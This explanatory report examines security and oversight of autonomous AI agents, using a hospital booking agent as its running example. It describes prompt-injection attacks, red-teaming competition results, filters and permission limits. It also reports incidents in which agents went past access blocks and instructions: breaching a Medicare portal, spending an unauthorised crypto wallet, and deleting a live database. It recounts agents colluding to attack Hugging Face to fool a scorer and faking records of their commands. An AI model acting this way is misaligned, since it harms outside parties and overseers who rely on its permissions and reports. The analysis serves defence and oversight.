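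Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment relevant to agents that check their own work. Researchers took wrong claims from a model's reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. This raised the rate at which the model openly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. A transcript would show only that the model had accepted a claim, and a reader would naturally assume that the model found it convincing. Researchers had to change the apparent source to discover how much it mattered.

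All the models in the 2025 tests are now old, and the rates for current models could be better or worse. The tests also covered question answering more than actions. For actions, an auditor can at least compare what the agent said with the tool calls it made, and the agencies recommend automatic alerts when an agent's stated intentions differ from its observed behaviour.

### Looking inside the model

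Interpretability tools examine the numbers a model calculates internally, called activations, to find out how it produces its output. In principle, they could show why an agent acted without relying on what the model writes. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

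An auditor would like to have that kind of evidence. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, and an agent's log can be thousands of times as long.

A less ambitious use is to pick out the runs that deserve a closer look. Naagarajan and Streif recorded a model's activations just before each of its actions. From successful runs only, they calculated the average, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, of each activation. They then measured how far each new step, t, was from normal:

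z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

Here h is the set of activations at step t, and d is the number of activations. A run's score is the z of its most unusual step. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the higher score 78.7% of the time. The equivalent figure was 55.1% for a comparison based on the text of the conversation and 43.3%, no better than guessing, for an AI model that read the transcript.

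The method performed much worse, at 62.4%, on failures that had produced no tool errors. When failures are rare, most of its alarms can also be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bookings are wrong and the hospital accepts alarms on 10% of the good ones. Even if the method caught all 20 errors, it would also raise 98 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be real. Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest using it to rank runs for human review. A high score also shows only that a step was unusual, not why the agent took it. To use the method, a hospital needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models don't usually provide.

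### Whether imperfect explanations are still useful

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi and colleagues argue that hospitals should stop relying on explanations of individual AI decisions, because current methods can't show whether a particular decision is sound. They consider thorough testing of the system a better safeguard. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

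In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with help from an AI model. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. When the researchers deliberately used a biased model, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Many clinicians could not tell from the explanation that the advice was bad. Written explanations might work differently.

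An explanation is more useful to a clinician if it gives her something to check. If an agent writes that it moved an appointment because the referral had expired on 3 March, she can look up the referral. This shows her whether the reason was a good one, though it doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. The six agencies similarly recommend that agents indicate where the key parts of a response came from.

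Engineers can also tolerate more errors, because they can test a suspected cause before they change anything. A method that identifies the right step a third of the time may save them hours on a 50-step log if ruling out a wrong guess takes only a few minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still warns against treating such results as conclusive. It recommends presenting an attribution as a structured claim that identifies the step, the evidence and how the error spread, so that another reviewer can challenge it.

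A regulator who has to decide whether a hospital or its vendor was at fault needs stronger evidence than an engineer looking for a bug. Wang and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on automated explanations could lead people to misjudge who was responsible, and they say their method should assist human analysis, not replace it. A regulator could instead require the hospital to rerun the failure with and without the suspected cause. This is possible only if the hospital has kept the agent's inputs and configuration from the day of the failure and the vendor still offers the same version of the model.

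## How can attackers exploit an agent that acts on its own?

Rerunning an agent may show that a misleading letter caused its mistake, but not whether someone wrote the letter to cause it. An attacker can deliberately cause the same failures that the appointment agent produces by accident, such as booking the wrong visit or opening another patient's record.

Suppose the hospital lets the appointment agent read emailed referral letters so that it can deal with expired referrals itself. Anyone who knows the email address can now send text to the agent. The agent also has credentials (keys or passwords) for the records system and can change bookings without asking anyone. If a letter contained hidden instructions, the agent might cancel appointments before anyone saw the letter. A chatbot that read the same letter might give a clerk a misleading summary, but the clerk would have a chance to notice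 before acting on it.

### Why models follow instructions from strangers

A letter with hidden instructions is an example of prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe another, in which a phishing email gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, and needs no access to the agent itself.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a command into a box meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command separately from the data, so that the database never treats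 the data as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the hospital's instructions, the patient's request and the letter as one stretch of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the letter as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, which makes attacks harder. But the model still processes the label and the letter the same way as all other text, so David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

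### Four classes of risk

The agencies sort the technical risks of agents into four classes. They add a fifth, accountability, for the difficulty of tracing what happened afterwards.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone else uses its identity | A calendar agent can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's |
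| Design and configuration | The operator adds unchecked components, checks permissions only at start-up or separates systems poorly | An agent keeps using a permission it should have lost |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways nobody intended, with or without an attacker | Hidden instructions make an agent send out private data |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass on errors or malicious content | One agent treats another's invented result as fact |

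One attack can involve all four. A prompt injection changes the agent's behaviour, the agent's privileges determine how much damage it can do, and its connections to other agents determine how far the damage spreads. So the list is probably more useful for finding missing protections than for classifying incidents.

### A compromised tool and a trusted agent

In the agencies' main example of a privilege risk, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews this access only once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the agent's decisions.

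An attacker then takes control of one of the agent's low-risk tools. The agencies don't say what the tool does, but it could be a currency converter with no authority to make payments. The attacker uses it to send carefully written requests to the agent, which can change contracts and approve payments. The agent does both without triggering an alert.

An agent that acts on its own can become what security specialists call a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can often fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who is behind each request. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can guarantee that it will correctly identify who is behind a request.

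The logs look legitimate because the agent made the payments under its real identity and within its permissions. An auditor who checks only whether the agent was allowed to make a payment will find nothing wrong. To trace the attack to the converter, she would need a record of what the agent read just before it paid.

### Stolen identities, tampered tools and spread

An attacker with an agent's credentials can impersonate the agent without tricking the model. Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys or tokens, which attackers can steal if an organisation stores them badly, leaves them unchanged or shares them among several agents. Making the model harder to trick doesn't prevent this. Monitoring software may miss the theft because the thief appears to be a familiar agent doing its usual work.

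Attackers can also tamper with the components an agent uses. They can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and the agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Some tools load new software while they run, so a hospital's check before installation may not cover everything the tool later does.

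In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent uses a third-party scheduling component that nobody has reviewed thoroughly. The system checks the agent's permissions only at start-up, so when an attacker takes over the component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker then reaches the billing and refund agents because the organisation has not separated them properly.

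An attack can spread further when agents trust one another. The agencies describe a system in which a small design flaw makes agents keep replanning and handing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents fail, and others accept invented results. An agent then picks a malicious tool, which sends back instructions that compromise a second agent and expose private documents. The original overload was not caused by an attacker, but it made the attack easier. Attackers can also overload a system deliberately, which could shut down a hospital's booking line without altering any appointments.

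### What public competitions found

The agencies' scenarios show what can happen, but not how often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws its evidence from a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, supported by government institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, including healthcare, finance, programming and the use of ordinary screens.

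In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. A fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking answer and misses the deadline.

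Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini they succeeded in all 37. Attacks worked most often on agents that called tools directly (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and programming agents (2.5%). A hospital's booking agent would usually call tools directly.

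These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve with a single message. Participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas an outsider would have to find this out or guess. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to fool. But each attack had only one turn, and a real attacker might build up to the harmful request over several messages. An agent may also read thousands of outside messages a day, so even a low success rate could let some attacks through.

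Attacks that worked against the strongest model, Opus 4.5, also worked between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that worked against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked against Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack once and try it on many organisations, even if those organisations use different models.

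A model's general capability was a poor predictor of its security. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models with higher scores on a science test, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help buyers choose a model.

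Earlier competitions had similar results. In a 2025 challenge run by the security firm Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute, participants made every model misbehave in all the ways the organisers had specified. The lowest attack success rate was 1.47%. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports about 60,000 rule violations on Gray Swan's platform, or one in every 25 conversations. The tasks and rules differed, so these figures don't show how much models have improved.

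### Newer models and repeated attempts

A benchmark from the summer of 2026 gives a better idea of recent progress. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, and it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. It replaced an older test that had become too easy for Claude models. The security expert Schneier (2026) reports the measured rates below in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The middle column shows what the rate after 15 attempts would be, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, p.

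| Model | Success on one attempt | Within 15, if independent | Within 15, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the calculated ones, so successes probably cluster in a few weak spots, which a determined attacker would look for. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. At a 0.2% success rate per attempt, sending one message to each of 1,000 equally exposed organisations would succeed about twice.

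Muse Spark, the most resistant model outside the Claude family, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The two other versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%, so a hospital that switches to another version of the same model could lose much of its protection. Anthropic helped design the test on which its own model did best, though the involvement of two government institutes makes the result more credible. Newer models have come out since.

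A model's resistance to attack also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted programming environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. On another benchmark, LivePI, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*. A vendor could accurately quote 0%, 10.7% or 17.8% for the same model, so a hospital should ask for results from a setup like its own.

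Opus 5 has since resisted on-screen attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios where the model operated a web browser in Anthropic's own software. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, a standard rule, would support a claim that fewer than about 2.3% of scenarios are vulnerable, but only if the 129 were a random sample of what attackers will try, and attackers don't choose at random.

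The main weakness of fixed tests is that their attacks don't adapt to the defence. Zou argues that this creates a false sense of security, and CAISI also says that tests must keep changing. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent, and one method was to plant false information in an agent's memory.

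Collecting more attacks may not help defend agents. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that thousands of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents.

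### Filters and their cost

A hospital could scan incoming letters and block any that seem to contain instructions for the agent. The agencies recommend such filters but say that controls on inputs only partially reduce the risk. A filter that looks for known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can always reword an instruction. A more sophisticated filter might recognise more reworded instructions, but it must also let through genuine letters, which often contain instructions such as "please book a scan before the consultation".

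Blocking too much makes an agent less useful. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection Defense on DoomArena* lists the results below, from a February 2026 comparison of defences for an agent built on a Gemini model. The last column appears to measure how well the agent does its ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Score on ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 73.6 |
| Repeat Prompt | 72.7% | 65.0 |
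| PiGuard | 5.6% | 55.1 |
| CausalArmor | 3.7% | 71.0 |

PiGuard stopped most attacks but lowered the agent's score by a quarter. CausalArmor stopped slightly more and lowered the score very little, so strong protection doesn't always make an agent much less useful. It is unclear how well either would work against attackers who had studied it. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences whose reported attack success rate had been 0%. With Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.6, the attack success rate after 200 attempts on the graphical interface was still 57.1%, down from 78.6% without them.

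### What limited permissions add

A limit on an agent's permissions still works after an attack has got past the filter and fooled the model. If the payment system doesn't let the purchasing agent change a supplier's contract, the agent can't change it, whatever messages it receives. David C therefore recommends relying mainly on conventional software that restricts what the agent can do, instead of just trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

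He cites the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the hospital a letter can't change an appointment, so the agent shouldn't be able to either while it is processing that letter. It could file the letter for a clerk or ask the clerk to confirm the new referral. The hospital would lose some of the convenience it wanted, because the agent could no longer read a letter and rebook the patient without help.

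Limiting an agent's permissions also can't stop attackers from misusing the access it needs. The competition's organisers deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. An email assistant must be able to mark messages as read, and an appointment agent must be able to cancel visits. The hospital can limit how many visits the agent cancels in an hour, but an attacker might still get it to cancel a specific patient's visit.

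### How far to trust agents for now

The agencies conclude that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access. They want organisations to prioritise containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Taken literally, their advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out some agents already in service. The voice agent at MUSC Health, for example, looks up prescriptions, which are sensitive.

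Some people think wider use can be secured by combining better models with several layers of defence. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that attack success drops to about zero when the company combines Opus 5 with software that detects injections and a protective mode in its programming agent. The reasoning is sound if the layers fail independently. For example, if the model resists 98% of attacks and a detector catches 90% of the rest, only 0.2% get through. But an attack that gets past the model may also get past a detector that works in a similar way, in which case the detector adds much less protection. Cherny's claim is also about Anthropic's own programming software, so it may not apply to a hospital agent that reads letters through another company's product.

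Schneier considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A reader of Schneier's post replied that nobody has proved general prevention impossible, and that future models might separate instructions from data. That is possible, but hospitals have to choose among the models that exist now.

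David C suggests asking whether a system can tolerate the risk that remains after all defences are in place. If it can't, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job. A hospital could probably accept a small chance that an outsider moves a routine appointment, since a clerk can move it back, but it should be much less willing to accept the same chance that an outsider changes a prescription.

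## How have agents overstepped their limits without an attacker?

Agents have also entered systems without permission when nobody was tricking them. In June and July 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into a data portal run by Australia's public health insurance scheme, and other OpenAI agents taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A filter against prompt injection would not have stopped them, because no outsider had sent them instructions.

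### Shortcuts, misreadings and persistence

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, the share of time it is running. Security updates often require a restart, so the agent disables them. If the restarts took ten minutes a month, disabling them would raise uptime from 99.98% to 100%. Without the updates, though, the system would become steadily easier to break into. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

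The appointment agent could do the same. Suppose the hospital scores it by the share of calls that end in a booking. The agent would then get the same score for giving the knee patient a ten-minute general follow-up as for finding her a valid referral, and a higher score than for passing her to a clerk.

An agent can also misread what someone wants. A caller who asks "could you move me to Thursday?" may want the appointment moved or only want to know whether Thursday is free. Clearer wording helps prevent misreadings but does less to prevent specification gaming, because the agent in the uptime example understood its instruction.

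The third problem is excessive persistence, in which an agent keeps looking for a way around a refusal. Agents need persistence to finish long tasks, so developers can't simply remove it. An agent should usually retry when a system times out and stop when a system denies it access, but both events may appear as short error messages in the middle of a long job.

### The Medicare statistics portal

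In the Australian case, OpenAI asked an internal model to research medical spending during a training exercise. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on spending under Medicare, the national insurance scheme. It got in early on 19 June Australian time (18 June UTC). The AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, describes an agent that bypassed repeated access blocks.

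OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

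Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said the agent had accessed public and non-public files, but that the government did not believe at that stage that it had reached personal information. He also said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

OpenAI disclosed more serious activity by the agent over those weeks. In its email, the company mentioned "a small test file" and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. In an apology published on 29 September and quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), the company said that the model had run commands, written files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It said its agents had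 also affected the websites of three other Australian agencies, but had not gained access to sensitive records there. The company said it still had no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

That is plausible, since Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics. But OpenAI had been just as reassuring about credentials 19 days earlier. The government seems to have been cautious too. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the government began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms, alongside a review of the incident.

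### Agents that questioned their own permission

There were other cases like the Medicare one. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page, most of them from May and June. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that OpenAI has not named. The site refused the model's first request, but the model got around the controls. The question of whether this was "ethical" appears several times in its written reasoning.

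On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. It first questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have taken them. OpenAI discovered this in September.

In both cases the model produced the right objection and acted anyway, so a hospital can't assume that an agent will follow a privacy rule just because it can explain it. The objection could still help a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning as it works, if the monitor can stop the agent before its next step.

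The hospital-bed case also suggests a possible cause. OpenAI used another AI model to grade the research, and that model marked some answers correct without consistently flagging how the agent had obtained them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher quoted by Forlini, thinks OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating in the same way, because a scoring program still gives credit for an answer when it fails to detect the cheating. If he is right, the agents' behaviour is a form of specification gaming learned in training. His explanation is reasonable, but testing it would require access to the training records.

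### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness they named could not be exploited.

The best account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a message board in a system the agents shared. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had found it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

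The agents soon had a way to produce a correct-looking answer to any task. They didn't rely on it, because they expected the automatic scorer to read each run's record and reject answers obtained by cheating. So they divided up the work of fooling the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, nearly all the agents using the board were taking part in the attack. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

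Hundreds of agents broke into another company largely to learn about a check they were trying to get past, but OpenAI had never switched that check on.

#### What the agents were after

According to the security firm Paubox, OpenAI said in July that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym. The Decoder reported at the time that the models had broken in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents sought solutions to particular tasks, and that others sought credentials or shared equipment.

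The agents' written reasoning alone would be weak evidence of motive, but in this case their actions matched it. Most of the tasks that the busiest coordinating agent assigned were about making cheating look legitimate, and many agents were already confident that their own task had no proper solution to steal.

The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and because, according to the investigators, they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined quickly. A developer testing one agent at a time would probably have missed this, since the group reached several milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

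In about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, an agent had made it appear that it ran one command when it had run another. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, and the stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But whatever the aim, a false record would mislead a hospital that relied on an agent's record of its own tool calls without checking it against other systems' logs.

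#### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. The investigators spent six days at the company and could not query the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". They had about 1,300 long records to read and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how badly the attack compromised Hugging Face, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

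Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. Nearly all the data did come from 7 to 13 July. The agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. However, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more records when they pointed out gaps. The conclusion about motive therefore looks fairly secure for that week, but it may not hold for the weeks before and after.

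### A gym class and a deleted database

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the gym's normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class that week. According to the ABC report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), he asked the assistant whether it was possible to move him to the top. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation. It tested this on the person first in line, and the cancellation went through. It then told Andrew he had moved up to third.

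Andrew had asked a question, and the assistant answered it by testing a cancellation on a stranger's real account. An engineer looking for flaws might reasonably run the same test on a dummy account. In a notice about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate says that the assistant couldn't reverse the action, and links it to specification gaming. Misreading the question as an instruction seems at least as good an explanation, because Andrew was asking about moving up and removing somebody else does achieve that, but he never told the assistant to do it.

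In the older case, from July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding assistant. He had told it to make no more changes without his approval, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. In messages that Lemkin published, the assistant wrote that it had "panicked", which reveals little about the cause. It also told him that he couldn't recover the data, but the system's rollback function restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

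### What the cases have in common

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Gym booking | Replit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Research medical spending | Pass a test of hacking skill | Book classes and ask about a waitlist | Build an application |
| Permission | Public data only | Its own task, isolated from other agents | The user's own bookings | Access to the live database, but an order to change nothing |
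| Barrier crossed | Repeated access blocks | Isolation between agents, then another company's security | A booking limit and other customers' control of their places | An instruction |
| Time to discovery | Up to 54 days | Access cut about two days after the attack took off | Almost at once, from the agent's own report | Soon afterwards, by the user |
| Known harm | Non-public files and credentials retrieved, files written | Intrusion into company systems, full extent not assessed by the investigators | A stranger lost a place on a waitlist | Live data deleted |
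| Reversible? | Files can be removed and credentials changed, but not the disclosure | Access can be ended, but not the disclosure | Not by the agent | Yes, by rollback |

Of these agents, only Replit's assistant misused technical access that its operator had given it. An instruction did not prevent the deletion, but removing that access would have. The other agents went beyond what anyone had granted them, and the systems they reached failed to stop them. So limiting an agent's permissions is only as effective as the security of the weakest system it can contact. A hospital could give its booking agent no rights over a supplier's website, and the agent could still change something there. Forlini reports that after its incidents, OpenAI stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, but a booking agent that needs outside websites can't work under such a rule.

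In the gym and Replit cases, the users were waiting for the result and quickly found out what the agent had done. Nobody was watching when the research agent entered the Medicare portal. Many of the agents that hospitals and utilities want would run overnight or handle thousands of calls, so they too would often act with nobody watching.

The severity of a failure had little to do with whether it could be undone. Lemkin lost a whole database but recovered it because the system kept earlier versions. The gym assistant cancelled a stranger's place, which was a trivial harm, but the system did not allow it to restore the place. Similarly, a hospital agent might be able to cancel an operation in one step but not recover the theatre slot once another patient has it.

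None of these agents worked for a hospital, a utility or a school. The two that did the most serious damage to outside organisations were in training or testing, and the main models involved were internal. These incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a commercial booking agent would misbehave, but better evidence of what agents can do when a task is blocked and the systems around them are weak.

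### Why there is no incident rate

Few figures exist on how much agents are used, and the count of incidents is clearly incomplete too. In August, Axios called the gym booking Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but the Medicare breach had happened almost two months earlier and was not yet public. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki, and that the company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters broke the story. Blumenthal's office puts the number of posts there at nearly 20,000.

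These discoveries also depended heavily on who was looking. According to The Next Web, OpenAI and Anthropic had learned of their agents' breakouts from manual audits or outside researchers, never from automated detection. Anthropic audited 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first disclosure. The number of runs is therefore known, but they were tests, and an audit can count only the breakouts it detects. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

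Even with a complete list of incidents, the rate would depend on what one counts. OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October and had reviewed billions of runs. If "billions" means two billion, that is about one incident per 100 million runs. But the Hugging Face attack alone involved about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents launched on the same test, or a few percent at most. Among the agents already active on the message board, the rate was over 90%. An agent's chance of joining the attack depended mostly on whether it had met the others, which no average over all runs would have predicted.

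## How do operators limit and supervise an agent?

A hospital that rents an agent usually can't change the model inside it, but the hospital can still decide which systems the agent reaches, which actions need a person's approval and how quickly staff can stop it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend about a hundred measures of this kind but don't rank them or estimate how much each reduces the risk. The table lists the main ones in the order an operator would encounter them.

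| Practice | What the operator does | Failure it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat modelling | Works out what could go wrong before deployment | A way in that nobody considered, such as an inbox open to strangers |
| Separate identity | Gives each agent its own cryptographic key and refuses any agent missing from a register | Impersonation, and actions nobody can trace to one agent |
| Least privilege | Grants only the access the task requires and checks every request | A fooled or mistaken agent doing damage far outside its job |
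| Isolation | Separates agents from each other and from systems they don't need | One compromised agent spreading the attack |
| Sandbox tests | Runs the agent on a copy of the system, with attacks and faults | Unsafe shortcuts that would otherwise first appear with real patients |
| Graduated autonomy | Starts with few permissions and adds more in stages | Mistakes on a large scale before anyone knows the failure rate |
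| Monitoring | Watches tool calls, permissions and goals for unusual changes | Failures that begin after deployment |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version of the agent and reverses its actions | Damage that continues or stays in place |
| Incident response | Rehearses how to detect, contain and recover from a failure | Delay while staff decide who may switch the agent off |

For threat modelling, the agencies refer operators to public catalogues of known attacks, but warn that these may miss attacks unique to agents. The hospital should also work out who can send text to the appointment agent and what the agent could do after reading it.

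The agencies also suggest dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". In the hospital, one agent could read the emailed referral letters but not change bookings. It would pass only a referral number and an expiry date to a second agent, which changes bookings but never sees a letter. A malicious letter could still make the first agent report a false date, but the letter's instructions would not reach the agent that can cancel appointments. Temporary credentials would limit the damage further if they covered only the booking the second agent is working on and expired when the call ended.

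Isolation can also fail. In a July statement on the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said OpenAI's models had reached the internet partly through a previously unknown flaw in software the company hosted internally. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for that test, so a commercial agent is less likely to attempt the same thing. Operators should still monitor the boundary of an isolated system.

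Sandbox tests have a different weakness, which is that agents may behave differently when being evaluated. The agencies recommend varying the timing of tests, the agent's level of autonomy and whether other agents are present, as they were in the Hugging Face attack.

Rolling back an appointment agent to last week's version stops it from making new mistakes of the same kind, but someone still has to find and correct the wrong bookings it already made. The hospital also needs enough clerks to take calls while the agent is off. That would be a lot of extra work at MUSC Health, where an agent handles a quarter of all calls.

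### Approval, live monitoring and later review

A person can check an agent's action before it happens, while it happens or afterwards. Only approval beforehand can prevent irreversible harm, such as a wrong dose, but the agent has to wait for it. With live monitoring, the agent proceeds unless someone interrupts. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can follow, so in practice software has to do most of the monitoring and raise alerts or pause the agent. Review afterwards takes the least staff time because staff can examine a sample, but it can only prevent later mistakes. It suits routine bookings, provided that someone finds the wrong ones before the patients arrive.

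The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where an error could do serious harm, such as when deleting critical records. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents is a weaker check if they all run on the same model, since they may miss the same errors.

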